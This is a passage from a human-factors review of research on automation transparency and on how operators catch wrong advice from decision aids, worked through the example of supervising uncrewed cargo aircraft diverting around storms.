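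A reminder can persuade people to make the effort to check, but it doesn't help them find the error. This may be why prompts worked better in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, the experiment with the pothole-inspecting drone. Participants could respond to a prompt by inspecting the road themselves, without having to find the fault in a particular calculation.

Another option is to have operators make their own judgement before they see the automation's advice. They can then compare the two, and any disagreement gives them a reason to check. The closest evidence from aviation comes from a task almost the same as the storm problem. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots replan flights with different versions of a planning tool. In one version, pilots sketched their own routes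 and the computer calculated the consequences. In another, the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. When the proposed route was poor, pilots who received it automatically were more likely to choose it. The early proposal seems to have influenced how they looked at the weather, as well as saving them the work of finding a route.

That experiment changed how much the computer did as well as when it gave advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) came closer to testing the order itself, though its task was far from aviation. In the study, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to accept wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation.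 People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most.

Judging first takes time on every decision, even though the advice is usually right. Suppose an operator takes 40 seconds to sketch a route and supervises twelve aircraft, each needing a decision every three minutes. Sketching every route would require eight minutes of work every three minutes. If the rule applied only to diversions that bring an aircraft near its fuel reserve, the operator might have to sketch a route only once or twice a shift. But the software would have to identify the dangerous decisions, and if it failed to account for a headwind, it might classify a dangerous diversion as routine.

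### Letting operators see the automation fail

If operators stop checking because they have never seen an error, trainers can show them some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 24 people who used a fault-diagnosis aid to manage a simulated process-control system. Those who experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, though still not all of it. People who checked less were also more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. This is encouraging evidence that experience of failure changes behaviour where instructions often don't, but the sample was too small for a reliable estimate of how many wrong decisions such training would prevent.

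In the flight-simulator data pooled by Wickens and colleagues, pilots missed 48% of unexpected events when these were the first in the experiment, and 29% of later ones. All of the improvement came from events visible through the window, where the miss rate fell from 50% to 23%. For events on the cockpit instruments, it was 41% in both cases. An operator on the ground has only instruments to look at, so these figures give little reason to expect that seeing one failure would help much. However, the figures come from different studies, and none of the comparisons was designed to test training.

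The effect of training may also wear off. Suppose a trainee sees two bad diversions in 20 practice runs and then 500 good ones at work. Someone who averaged all this experience would lower their estimate of p from 10% to about 0.4%. Refresher sessions could raise it again. Supervisors could also insert simulated bad diversions during quiet shifts, much as airport X-ray systems add fictitious weapons to images of real luggage, provided the software never sends the simulated route to an aircraft.

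Trainers should choose practice failures carefully. If every failure involves an obviously closed runway, operators may learn to look for closed runways and still overlook a missing headwind. Frequent artificial failures could also make them suspicious of good advice, particularly if they cannot tell which kinds of situation are risky. If the display gave its usual reassuring fuel figure in a practice case but a pilot's radio report contradicted it, the operator would learn both that the planner can be wrong and where to look.

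## Whether transparency displays help operators catch wrong advice

Researchers disagree about how much transparency displays help operators catch wrong advice. In the IMPACT experiments, students rejected more wrong advice when the display showed more information. A longer series of experiments on uncrewed vehicles, most of them from the University of Western Australia, has mostly found that fuller displays lead students to accept more correct advice but not to reject more wrong advice.

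The evidence was already mixed when this series began. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved people's performance, but further information made it worse in some studies. Bhaskara concluded that researchers could not yet tell designers how much information to show, or what kind.

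### The Australian task

Each mission starts with a map of a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, which may fly, drive or sail. The student has to send the better one, judged on arrival time, how easily others could detect it, and fuel use. Lower numbers are better on all three criteria, but their weights change from mission to mission. On an easy mission, one criterion might carry 80% of the weight, so the student can compare the vehicles on that one alone. On a harder mission, two criteria might carry 45% each.

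The map also has four yellow symbols for environmental factors such as rain or traffic. A label beside each symbol shows the criterion it affects and the size of the effect. A factor counts only if it lies on a vehicle's path, so the student has to ignore the others. A decision aid called the Recommender makes the same calculation and offers one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. When its advice is wrong, it has left out or miscalculated a relevant factor.

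Suppose arrival time carries 80% of the weight. Vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 25, but rain on vehicle 1's path adds ten minutes, so vehicle 2 is better. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain and recommends vehicle 1. The plainer display shows only how heavily the aid weighed each criterion, but the student can catch the error by adding the rain delay to the 20 minutes on the map. The fuller display adds the bar graphs described earlier. Vehicle 1's bar shows 20 minutes and has no rain symbol above it, so a student who compares the bar with the map can see that the aid left out the rain.

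The fuller display also makes it easier to agree with the wrong answer. Vehicle 1's bar is shorter and has a green border, and a table labels that vehicle "better" on arrival time. The bars and the table come from the same faulty calculation as the advice, so a student who reads only those finds support for Plan A.

Some of the aid's errors were too small to change which vehicle was better, so a student who spotted a missing symbol still had to work out whether it mattered.

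### More agreement and less checking

*Effect of Automation Transparency in the Management of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) was one of the earliest experiments and had the worst result for transparency displays. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people with more transparent displays were more inclined to agree with the aid, rejected less of its wrong advice and had lower sensitivity (d′). The lower sensitivity is the most worrying part because it suggests that the extra information made people worse at telling good advice from bad, not just more likely to agree.

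Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured checking directly in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants in a similar task could verify the aid's advice with a calculator, but doing so cost them money. As mentioned earlier, participants checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice when the stakes were higher. They also reported a higher workload on those decisions.

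The more transparent display did not make decisions more accurate. Participants who had it used the calculator less and no longer spent extra time on high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues regard this as a benefit, which is reasonable if the display replaced the calculator and so saved people time and money. But the display repeats the aid's own arithmetic, while a calculator gives an independent answer, so an operator whose route planner has left out a headwind would be better off with the calculator.

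### Reliable and unreliable advice

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by Gegoff and others, is the closest test in the series of whether a display still protects operators from wrong advice when the automation is usually right. The 193 participants each completed 120 missions with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Half of them saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and the other half also saw how the aid had calculated those scores. Even the scores-only display therefore showed more than the less transparent display in most of the other experiments.

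Participants had a lower hit rate with the simpler display when the aid was less reliable, but the hit rate hardly depended on reliability with the fuller display. There was strong statistical evidence for this difference between the displays (p < .001). Gegoff's team concluded that transparency had removed the disuse that unreliable automation tends to cause.

But to score a "hit" in this experiment, participants had to accept correct advice and also say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who accepted the right plan but overlooked a harmless miscalculation did not score a hit. The less reliable aid probably made more of these harmless errors, and they were harder to see on the simpler display. Some of the apparent disuse may therefore have been cases where participants accepted good advice but missed an error in the figures.

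With the fuller display, participants rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations when the aid was 65% reliable, but only 65% when it was 90% reliable. Gegoff's team concluded that transparency did not prevent the misuse associated with highly reliable automation. They suggested that participants had examined the display less closely when the aid was more reliable, as theories of monitoring predict.

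The drop from 76% to 65% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published p-value of .02 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .04. The effect of reliability on correct rejections also did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = .12), so the experiment does not establish that the fuller display made people more vulnerable to wrong advice from a reliable aid. At 90% reliability, participants accepted about a third of the wrong advice with either display (the correct rejection rate was 65% with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one). These rates are imprecise because each participant with the reliable aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

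The published analysis of this experiment found no significant overall effect of the display on correct rejections, and it compared the .76 rate with the rate for the more reliable aid. Tatasciore and colleagues later wrote that higher transparency had improved the rejection of wrong advice in the experiment when reliability was low, but the analysis doesn't support that.

Fewer bad plans can get through even when the correct rejection rate is lower, if the aid gives wrong advice less often. Suppose 35 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and the operator catches 76% of them. The operator accepts about eight bad plans. If only ten are wrong and the operator catches 65%, the operator accepts three or four. The better aid makes the operation safer, but the operator contributes much less to that safety, catching six or seven errors instead of 27.

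The few comparable studies show a similar pattern. Gegoff's team describe an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm (a large group of vehicles that coordinate with one another), in which the automation was 70% or 90% reliable. Higher reliability led people to accept more correct advice, but also to accept more advice without checking it and to misuse the automation more. Transparency made people's decisions more accurate overall and raised their trust, but it did not detectably change the effect of reliability on any of these measures. Another study, with an infantry squad's robot that was 67% or 100% reliable, found only that people trusted the reliable robot more. That study could not show whether transparency helps people catch wrong advice, because the reliable robot never gave any.

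### Counting the errors

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore's team gives the clearest view of where the improvement comes from. The averages given earlier for students without confidence labels were .85 and .91 for hits, and .72 and .73 for correct rejections. (One table in the paper has the overall hit rates for the two displays the wrong way round, but the text and the more detailed results agree with these figures.) Putting them into the formulas for sensitivity and response bias gives:

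Plainer display: d′ = 1.04 + 0.58 = 1.62, and c = −½(1.04 − 0.58) = −0.23

Fuller display: d′ = 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95, and c = −½(1.34 − 0.61) = −0.36

Like the published averages, these figures show better sensitivity and a stronger leaning towards agreement.

The students' better sensitivity should help them reject wrong advice, but their stronger leaning towards agreement should lead them to accept more of it. Signal detection theory can estimate what would have happened if they had gained the sensitivity but kept their original leaning. The last column of the table shows this estimate for 100 missions, 25 of them with wrong advice.

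| | Plainer display | Fuller display | Fuller display, original leaning (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .85 | .91 | .89 |
| Correct rejection rate | .72 | .73 | .77 |
| Correct advice rejected | 11.25 | 6.75 | 8.6 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 7 | 6.75 | 5.7 |
| All errors | 18.25 | 13.5 | 14.2 |

The fuller display reduced the students' errors by 4.75 per 100 missions. They rejected 4.5 fewer good plans but accepted only 0.25 fewer bad ones. If their overall tendency to accept or reject plans had stayed the same, they would have accepted about one fewer bad plan per 100 missions than they did, but rejected about two more good ones.

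That trade-off would be worthwhile if accepting a bad plan is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which may well be true in a storm. The 1.7 figure is only a rough guide because the calculation treats the group's average rates as if they came from one person.

The correct rejection rate probably did not stay flat in this group by chance, since the other 67 students, who also saw confidence labels, had the same rates of .72 and .73. Individual students varied widely, with a standard deviation of about .2, so the experiment could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, though probably not one of ten.

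The result looks worse when compared with the students' performance without the aid. In 20 practice missions before the experiment, the group without confidence labels chose the right vehicle 84% of the time on their own. If they had ignored the aid and chosen with the same accuracy, they would have been right on 21 of the 25 missions with wrong advice, instead of about 18. The advice seems to have caused some errors that the display did not help them avoid. The comparison is a little unfair because the missions with wrong advice all depended on some environmental factor and were probably harder than average.

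### Why better information might not reduce misuse

A display can make each check more effective and still leave misuse unchanged if people check less often. Suppose an operator with a plain display checks 90% of recommendations and finds 80% of the errors in them, catching 72% of all errors. With a fuller display, the same operator checks only 77% of recommendations but finds 95% of the errors in them, catching 73% of all errors. These figures are invented, but they produce almost the same rates as the 2024 experiment. The reduced use of the calculator in the experiment by Loft and colleagues also suggests that people sometimes check less.

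The students' decision times also fit this explanation. Correct decisions took 11.9 seconds on average with the plainer display and 10.7 seconds with the fuller one. With the fuller display, the students may have checked less, or they may have checked just as much but more efficiently because the graphs reduced the arithmetic they had to do.

Alternatively, students may have looked at the evidence of an error without understanding it. Gegoff's team say they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data, and suggest recording eye movements or covering parts of the display until a participant chooses to uncover them. If operators are not looking, the remedies include higher stakes and practice with failures. If they look at the bars but don't notice that the rain symbol is missing, the designer should change how the display marks the omission.

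In the first of two experiments with a ship collision-avoidance aid, Pharmer and colleagues changed only the instructions, telling some participants which features of the situation the aid used to make its recommendations. These participants were more likely to comply with the aid, and performed better as a result. Transparency can improve performance in this way when people reject too much good advice, even if they do not become any better at finding errors.

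### Time pressure, second tasks and differences between people

Operators managing several aircraft have less time to check advice than most of these students had. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission. The shorter limit made their use of the aid less accurate and raised their workload. The fuller display improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit.

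An earlier experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft added a second task that participants did without automation. Again, the fuller display improved sensitivity but did not make up for the harm the extra work did to performance. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the gain in both experiments came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice, and participants were more inclined to agree with the advice.

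A designer therefore could not use the fuller display to justify giving an operator more aircraft, even though it still helped busy participants.

The benefit also seems to depend on a person's attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared three levels of transparency in an uncrewed-vehicle task. Greater transparency improved the use of automation among participants with higher attention control but did not benefit those with lower attention control. This may partly explain the wide spread in the 2024 results. An operations centre that tested a new display only on its best operators could overestimate how much it would help the rest.

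### Six experiments together

In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments that compared plainer and fuller displays on the vehicle-selection task. The analysis gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and allowed the true effect to differ between experiments. On average, the fuller display improved hit rates and sensitivity and increased the tendency to agree with the advice, but it had no reliable effect on correct rejection rates. These results are the strongest evidence that the pattern in the 2024 experiment is typical of the task.

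The two newest experiments in the pool, described earlier for their test of explanations on request, gave weaker support for the fuller display than the older ones. In the first, the fuller display raised the hit rate from .88 to .92 and moved c from −.30 to −.48. The correct rejection rate was slightly lower than with the plainer display, though that difference could be chance. In the second, sensitivity was clearly better with the fuller display among students using each display in the last part of the session, but no better among those using each in the first part. Students may need practice before the bar graphs help them, so experiments lasting a couple of hours could underestimate what a trained operator would gain.

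The pool probably also gives a somewhat favourable picture of transparency. All four of the older experiments in it found better sensitivity with the fuller display, so it cannot include the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which found the opposite. It probably also omits the experiment by Loft and colleagues, which found no improvement in accuracy. Leaving these out may be justified, since the earlier tasks were similar but not identical and the displays were different. But the pooled result is not an average of every Australian experiment on the subject.

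### How accuracy can improve while misuse persists

Broader reviews are mostly positive. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, along with earlier reviews, as evidence that greater transparency can improve how accurately people use automation without slowing decisions or raising workload. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, also found several benefits. In one of the experiments they reviewed, people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones when the automation was more transparent.

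However, the studies in that review measured performance in many ways, including response time, event detection and people's ratings of their own work. Some found that transparency sped up evasive manoeuvres by uncrewed aircraft or the evaluation of a proposed plan, but these results do not show how often people accepted wrong advice. Even studies that measured the accuracy of decisions often combined both kinds of error in one score.

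A combined score gives very little weight to wrong advice when automation is reliable. If r is reliability, H the hit rate and CR the correct rejection rate, then:

overall accuracy = r × H + (1 − r) × CR

The hit rate counts three times as much as the correct rejection rate at 75% reliability, and 19 times as much at 95%. The table applies the formula to the rates from the 2024 experiment and to an operator who accepts all advice without checking it. The calculation holds the students' rates constant as reliability rises, though they would probably change.

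| Reliability | Plainer display | Fuller display | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82% | 87% | 75% |
| 95% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 85% | 91% | 99% |

When an aid is right 95% of the time, an operator who never checks its advice gets the highest overall accuracy, despite accepting every bad plan. A display could therefore raise overall accuracy by making operators more complacent, and this would look like a success in a review that recorded only that measure.

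Sensitivity (d′) avoids part of this problem because it is not affected by good advice being more common than bad. But d′ can rise either because operators accept more good advice or because they reject more bad advice. The rise from 1.62 to 1.95 in the 2024 experiment could also have come from rejecting 82% of the wrong advice instead of 72%, with no change in the hit rate. The students would then have accepted between four and five bad plans per 100 missions instead of seven. It is impossible to tell from the two values of d′ alone which change occurred.

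Short summaries can omit this distinction. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society introduces the 2025 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues with the sentence "Greater system transparency improves human accuracy of automation use." This fairly describes the pooled sensitivity result, but a designer looking for a way to stop operators accepting bad diversions could easily conclude from it that the display had solved the problem.

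Not every review finds an overall benefit. Rajabiyazdi's doctoral research at the University of Toronto included a meta-analysis of ten studies that did not show that transparency improves task performance on average. This doesn't prove that there is no average effect, especially since the studies used such different tasks and displays, but it suggests that the benefit depends heavily on what the display shows and what the operator has to do with it.

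### What supporters can reply

Tatasciore's team call the 2024 experiment strong support for transparency, but they warn designers that transparency may also lead people to rely too much on wrong advice. They have good reasons for this view. The fuller display cut total errors by about a quarter without adding to workload, and needless rejections of good advice matter too. Apart from the experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, the series offers little evidence that fuller displays increase the share of wrong advice that people accept.

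Supporters can also cite experiments in which misuse fell. Mercado and colleagues found this in the first IMPACT experiment, and Wright and colleagues found it when a convoy agent gave short reasons for its suggestions. The type of error may explain much of the disagreement. In those experiments, participants had received a fact that the agent lacked and could see from the display that the agent's assumption was out of date. In the Australian task, participants usually had to check a calculation by comparing symbols and numbers in different parts of the screen.

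A display would then help less with the missing headwind than with an out-of-date reason such as "airport closed". This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differed in other ways. IMPACT participants had up to two minutes for each decision, and the advice they received was wrong more often, so they had more time and more reason to check it. Researchers would need to put both types of error into the same task to test the explanation properly.

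Another reply is that the Australian participants were mostly students. Tatasciore's team cite studies of experts in more realistic settings, which have generally found better performance with greater transparency. One of these, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), tested transparency in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. But experts in such studies often supervise automation and step in when needed, rather than accepting or rejecting individual recommendations. The studies can therefore show that transparency helps people run a plant without measuring how much wrong advice they would catch.

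The strongest practical reply may be that designers can make errors easier to find. A designer could list the factors on each path in one column and the values the aid used in the next, so that an overlooked factor left an obvious gap and students did not have to match the map with the bar graphs. For the storm diversion, the screen would show "Forecast headwind: 30 knots" beside "Headwind used in fuel calculation: 0". The first figure would have to come directly from the weather service, because a planner that never received the forecast could not supply it.

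## Whether laboratory results carry over to aircraft that rarely fail

A display that makes errors easy to find helps only if the operator checks it. In most of the experiments described so far, the aids were wrong in 10% to 40% of cases, so participants had good reason to check. Automation good enough to fly cargo over a city might be wrong once in thousands of decisions, which would give its operators less reason to check.

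### How the experiments differ from the job

Studies of professionals use unreliable automation too. Ranes and colleagues tested working Army aviators with automation set to 70% and 90% reliability. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which cites Wickens and Dixon, an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may be worse than no aid. The IMPACT agent, at 62.5%, was below that range.

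The experiments also differ from the job in how much people find out about whether their decisions were right. In the ship collision-avoidance study, for example, students got feedback after every trial. An operator who accepts a northern diversion may never find out that another route would have been better. Unless the aircraft gets into trouble, a wrong proposal will seem to the operator who accepted it to have been a good one.

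Most participants also made one decision at a time and finished within a few hours. Research reviewed in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* shows that people get worse at spotting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. Short sessions therefore probably overstate how well an operator would spot a failure near the end of a night shift.

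The effect of using mostly students as participants is harder to judge. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* reanalysed three nuclear simulator studies to support the use of students in place of experts. One study had 71 students and another had 18 expert operators. But the reanalysis compared workload, and people who find a task equally demanding may still notice different errors.

### One wrong proposal in 200 shifts

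If the route planner is wrong once in 10,000 proposals and an operator receives 50 proposals a shift, the operator will see a wrong one every 200 shifts on average, or roughly once a year. The intervals vary by chance, so about 37% of operators will see none in their first 200 shifts, and about 14% will see none in 400.

The same errors are common across the company. With 100 operators on duty each day, the planner makes 5,000 proposals a day and one error every two days. If operators caught 73% of the errors, as students did with the fuller display in the 2024 Australian experiment, one bad diversion would get through about every seven days. If they caught a third, one would get through every three days.

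Operators can't fix this just by being more suspicious, because they would reject far too many good proposals. Signal detection theory gives the best response bias for an operator who knows how reliable the planner is:

c = −ln[r / ((1 − r) × V)] / d′

Here r is reliability, and V is the harm of accepting a bad proposal divided by the harm of rejecting a good one. The table uses a d′ of 1.95, the value calculated earlier for students with the fuller display. It covers the 10,000 proposals an operator receives in 200 shifts.

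| Harm of accepting a bad proposal, compared with rejecting a good one | Chance of rejecting the bad proposal | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.01% | 0 |
| 100 times | 8% | 4 |
| 1,000 times | 42% | 155 |
| 10,000 times | 84% | 1,650 |

An operator who thinks accepting a bad diversion is as harmful as rejecting a good one should accept practically every diversion. Even if accepting a bad diversion is a thousand times as harmful, an operator following the best policy still accepts most bad diversions, and rejects about 155 good ones for every bad one encountered.

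A better display could change this by making good and bad proposals easier to tell apart. If it raised d′ to 3, the operator in the third row would catch 77% of bad proposals and reject only about 117 good ones. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from applying the theory well beyond the conditions in which researchers have tested it. But they suggest that improving d′ is still worthwhile when failures are rare, provided operators keep looking at the display.

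### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. The usual example is a baggage screener who looks at thousands of X-ray images and hardly ever sees a weapon. When targets are rare, people more readily decide that nothing is there, much as the best policy in the table does. Rarity can also make them stop searching sooner, so an operator may miss an error that is in plain view on the screen.

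Some evidence links this effect to automation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more automation failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than when they performed the task by hand. The same review reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when the aid doesn't explain its behaviour, which offers some support for transparency displays. The Australian experiment that varied reliability had similar results, but even its more reliable aid was wrong one time in ten.

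In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants monitored displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The same US research team came closer to real conditions in *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), in which 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors in that time, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

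A false alarm is probably easier to notice than a miss because the automation does something, whereas a miss leaves the screen looking normal. The missing headwind is closer to a miss in this respect. Participants who noticed the failures also spent longer looking at the centre feed, which fits the idea that many of the others weren't looking in the right place.

In an experiment by Sibley and colleagues, trust fell among people who detected the automation's failures and rose among those who did not. This suggests how overtrust could grow in a control room, since an operator who overlooks an error believes the automation has succeeded again. The experiment had no comparison group with frequent failures, so it cannot show how many errors people missed because failures were rare. It also did not compare a plain display with a transparent one.

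### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new display raises the correct rejection rate from 72% to 82%. For an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong proposals they need with each display is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.10² ≈ 274

They would therefore need 548 wrong proposals for the two displays. This assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is generous if the same operators contribute several each. The total number of proposals depends on how often the automation is wrong:

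| Share of proposals that are wrong | Proposals needed | Shifts needed, at 50 proposals each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,192 | 44 |
| 1% | 54,800 | 1,096 |
| 0.01% | 5,480,000 | 109,600 |

If automation is wrong once in 10,000 proposals, 100 operators working 200 shifts a year would need about five and a half years to encounter more than 500 wrong proposals. Someone would then have to identify them among more than five million proposals.

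Laboratory researchers make the automation fail more often to collect enough data. If a quarter of its advice is wrong, each participant can provide dozens of useful observations in an afternoon. But participants then see an error every few minutes and soon learn to expect more, so the experiment no longer tests very reliable automation.

Researchers can instead plant one failure after a long run of successes. Each participant then provides only one observation, because anyone who notices the first failure will be more alert for a second. Detecting the ten-point improvement would take 548 participants. Sibley and colleagues had 73, so their 34% detection rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

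A simulator with rare planted failures can show whether people who have seen the automation succeed many times notice when it goes wrong, where they were looking, and whether one display works better than another. It cannot reproduce a year of uneventful shifts, and even two failures in 40 minutes is far more than an operator would meet. Volunteers may be unusually watchful because they suspect that the researchers have planned a failure, but they also know the task less well than someone who does it every day, so their results could be better or worse than an operator's.

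A company could plant simulated failures in real control rooms, as suggested earlier for training. Planting one every ten shifts would mean one failure in 500 proposals, 20 times the natural rate in this example. The company could then measure how well operators catch errors when they meet one about every two weeks. That detection rate would apply as long as the company kept planting failures, but it could fall again unnoticed if the company stopped.

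### Airline pilots and the landing planner

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, a NASA and US Air Force Research Laboratory study by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, is the study of professionals closest to the storm problem. It tested 12 commercial pilots, 11 of whom had more than 10,000 flight hours. Each pilot worked through six scenarios at a simulated ground station, diverting six aircraft under time pressure in each. A planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft.

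Every pilot used three displays. The simplest showed the recommendation and basic facts such as runway length and distance. The second added the chance of landing on the first attempt, and the third also showed the reasons for that estimate, such as weather on the approach. With all three, pilots could open the airport weather broadcasts and approach charts to check the planner's advice.

Sadler and colleagues found that trust ratings were lowest with the plainest display and highest with the fullest. With the plainest display, pilots checked the data behind 62–65% of recommendations, compared with 28–44% with the other two (p = .015). When the planner had found a safe option, pilots using the plainest display looked into other airports for 74% of aircraft, compared with 37–38% for pilots using the fuller ones. When every option was risky, pilots did so for about three quarters of aircraft,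 whichever display they used.

The pilots therefore seem to have used the success figure to decide where to spend their time, as supporters of confidence displays would hope. Adding the reasons made no detectable difference to how much they checked, although 12 pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect. This gives designers some reason to doubt that busy professionals will read explanations.

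The planner always recommended the option it calculated to be best, so the study did not test whether pilots would catch wrong advice. The drop in checking could have been an efficient use of time or a sign of complacency.

Pilots also accepted fewer recommendations for the high-risk aircraft (p = .046), even though the planner had no better option. An option with a 55% chance of landing at the first attempt can be the best available, but a pilot may take that figure as a sign that the planner has chosen badly. Transparency had no significant effect on agreement with the planner (p > .10), although the paper's abstract links it to greater agreement. Agreement was already between 73% and 95%, which left little room for an increase.

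*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier, simpler experiment with the planner's predecessor, also using 12 commercial pilots and three levels of explanation. The pilots judged how safe the proposed diversions were and ranked them, but did not carry them out. The level of explanation affected their trust in the planner.

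The same report describes simulator research by Meuleau and others that shows why disuse also matters. Many pilots preferred long runways to short ones with better weather and winds, and those who chose a worse diversion to get a longer runway tended to crash. The researchers thought that showing the risk more clearly might have changed these pilots' minds, and a display that increased agreement could have prevented crashes.

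### Fighter pilots and automatic recovery

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), a rarely needed form of automation, on F-16 fighters since 2014. It takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. It is mainly for pilots who have become disoriented or passed out under high g-forces. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

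Pilots can see when Auto-GCAS is about to take over because two arrow-like chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as that point nears. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed test pilots and interviewed 15 of them. The pilots said that the chevrons helped them anticipate the system's actions, but the main influence on their trust was how well it avoided unnecessary activations.

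Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit and rated their anxiety. Engineers used the results to work out how late the system could wait before taking over, so that pilots would not find it a nuisance. The system still activated unnecessarily at times. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep counted three such activations in 1,000 hours of flying by their unit.

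Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, raised the same possibility after a year of interviews with operational F-16 pilots. Overall, they found that pilots trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism about it. Both studies relied on pilots' own accounts, so neither shows whether the chevrons changed how anyone flew.

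A similar problem could affect supervisors of cargo aircraft. An operator who can see exactly how much fuel an aircraft will have left might become comfortable with smaller reserves. The display would then reduce the safety margin it was supposed to protect, and a headwind missing from the estimate would be more dangerous.

Auto-GCAS is also an alternative to relying on a person to catch every rare danger. According to Lyons and colleagues, earlier systems that only warned the pilot had not prevented enough of these crashes. Pilots may not respond to a warning if they are disoriented, and cannot if they are unconscious. For uncrewed aircraft, an independent system could similarly block any route that would use up the fuel reserve, even if the operator missed the problem. This works best for dangers that software can define clearly, and the system would need its own source of wind data.

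### Licensed nuclear crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, by Skraaning and Jamieson, reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, crews appeared to perform better with displays that showed what automation was doing to individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and safety interlocks. In the third, where automation carried out whole operating procedures and dedicated displays showed its activity, the benefit did not reappear.

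These experiments measured performance as well as opinion, and the participants were qualified for the work. The third is the most relevant to uncrewed aircraft, because a route planner that weighs several goals and proposes a course of action is more like procedure automation than a valve controller. The tasks and displays also changed between experiments, so one failure to replicate does not prove that transparency is useless for such systems. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent.

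In a later report, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed the research on the SAT model and judged it too early to call the model validated. Designers had interpreted its levels differently from one experiment to the next, so it is hard to attribute a good or bad result to the model. The effects on workload were mostly weak, and the effects on trust and situation awareness were inconsistent.

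But they also point to the danger of showing too little. They discuss the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft and MCAS, an automatic flight-control function that its developers designed to work without the pilots noticing. Hidden automation may be convenient while it works, but when it fails, the crew has to discover that it exists as well as what has gone wrong.

### Two hundred hours in an optionally piloted aircraft

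There is less evidence from uncrewed flight. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, analysed about 200 hours of tests with a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot could fly on board, or a remote pilot could supervise from the ground. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs of the aircraft's performance, and estimated how much they had trusted the automation at each moment.

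The pilots estimated how much trust they had needed to leave the automation in control. This threshold was low while taxiing and highest during landing. The videos support part of this account, showing a pilot's hand hovering over the disconnect switch when the risk seemed high. In cruise, the automation flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot, and trust slowly grew.

That growth in trust may not have matched the automation's ability to handle an emergency. A smooth ride in steady flight is weak evidence that the software will cope with a missing weather report or a sudden storm. During take-off, vibration and acceleration made people on board more wary. An operator on the ground would not feel them, so the display might need to provide a similar warning.

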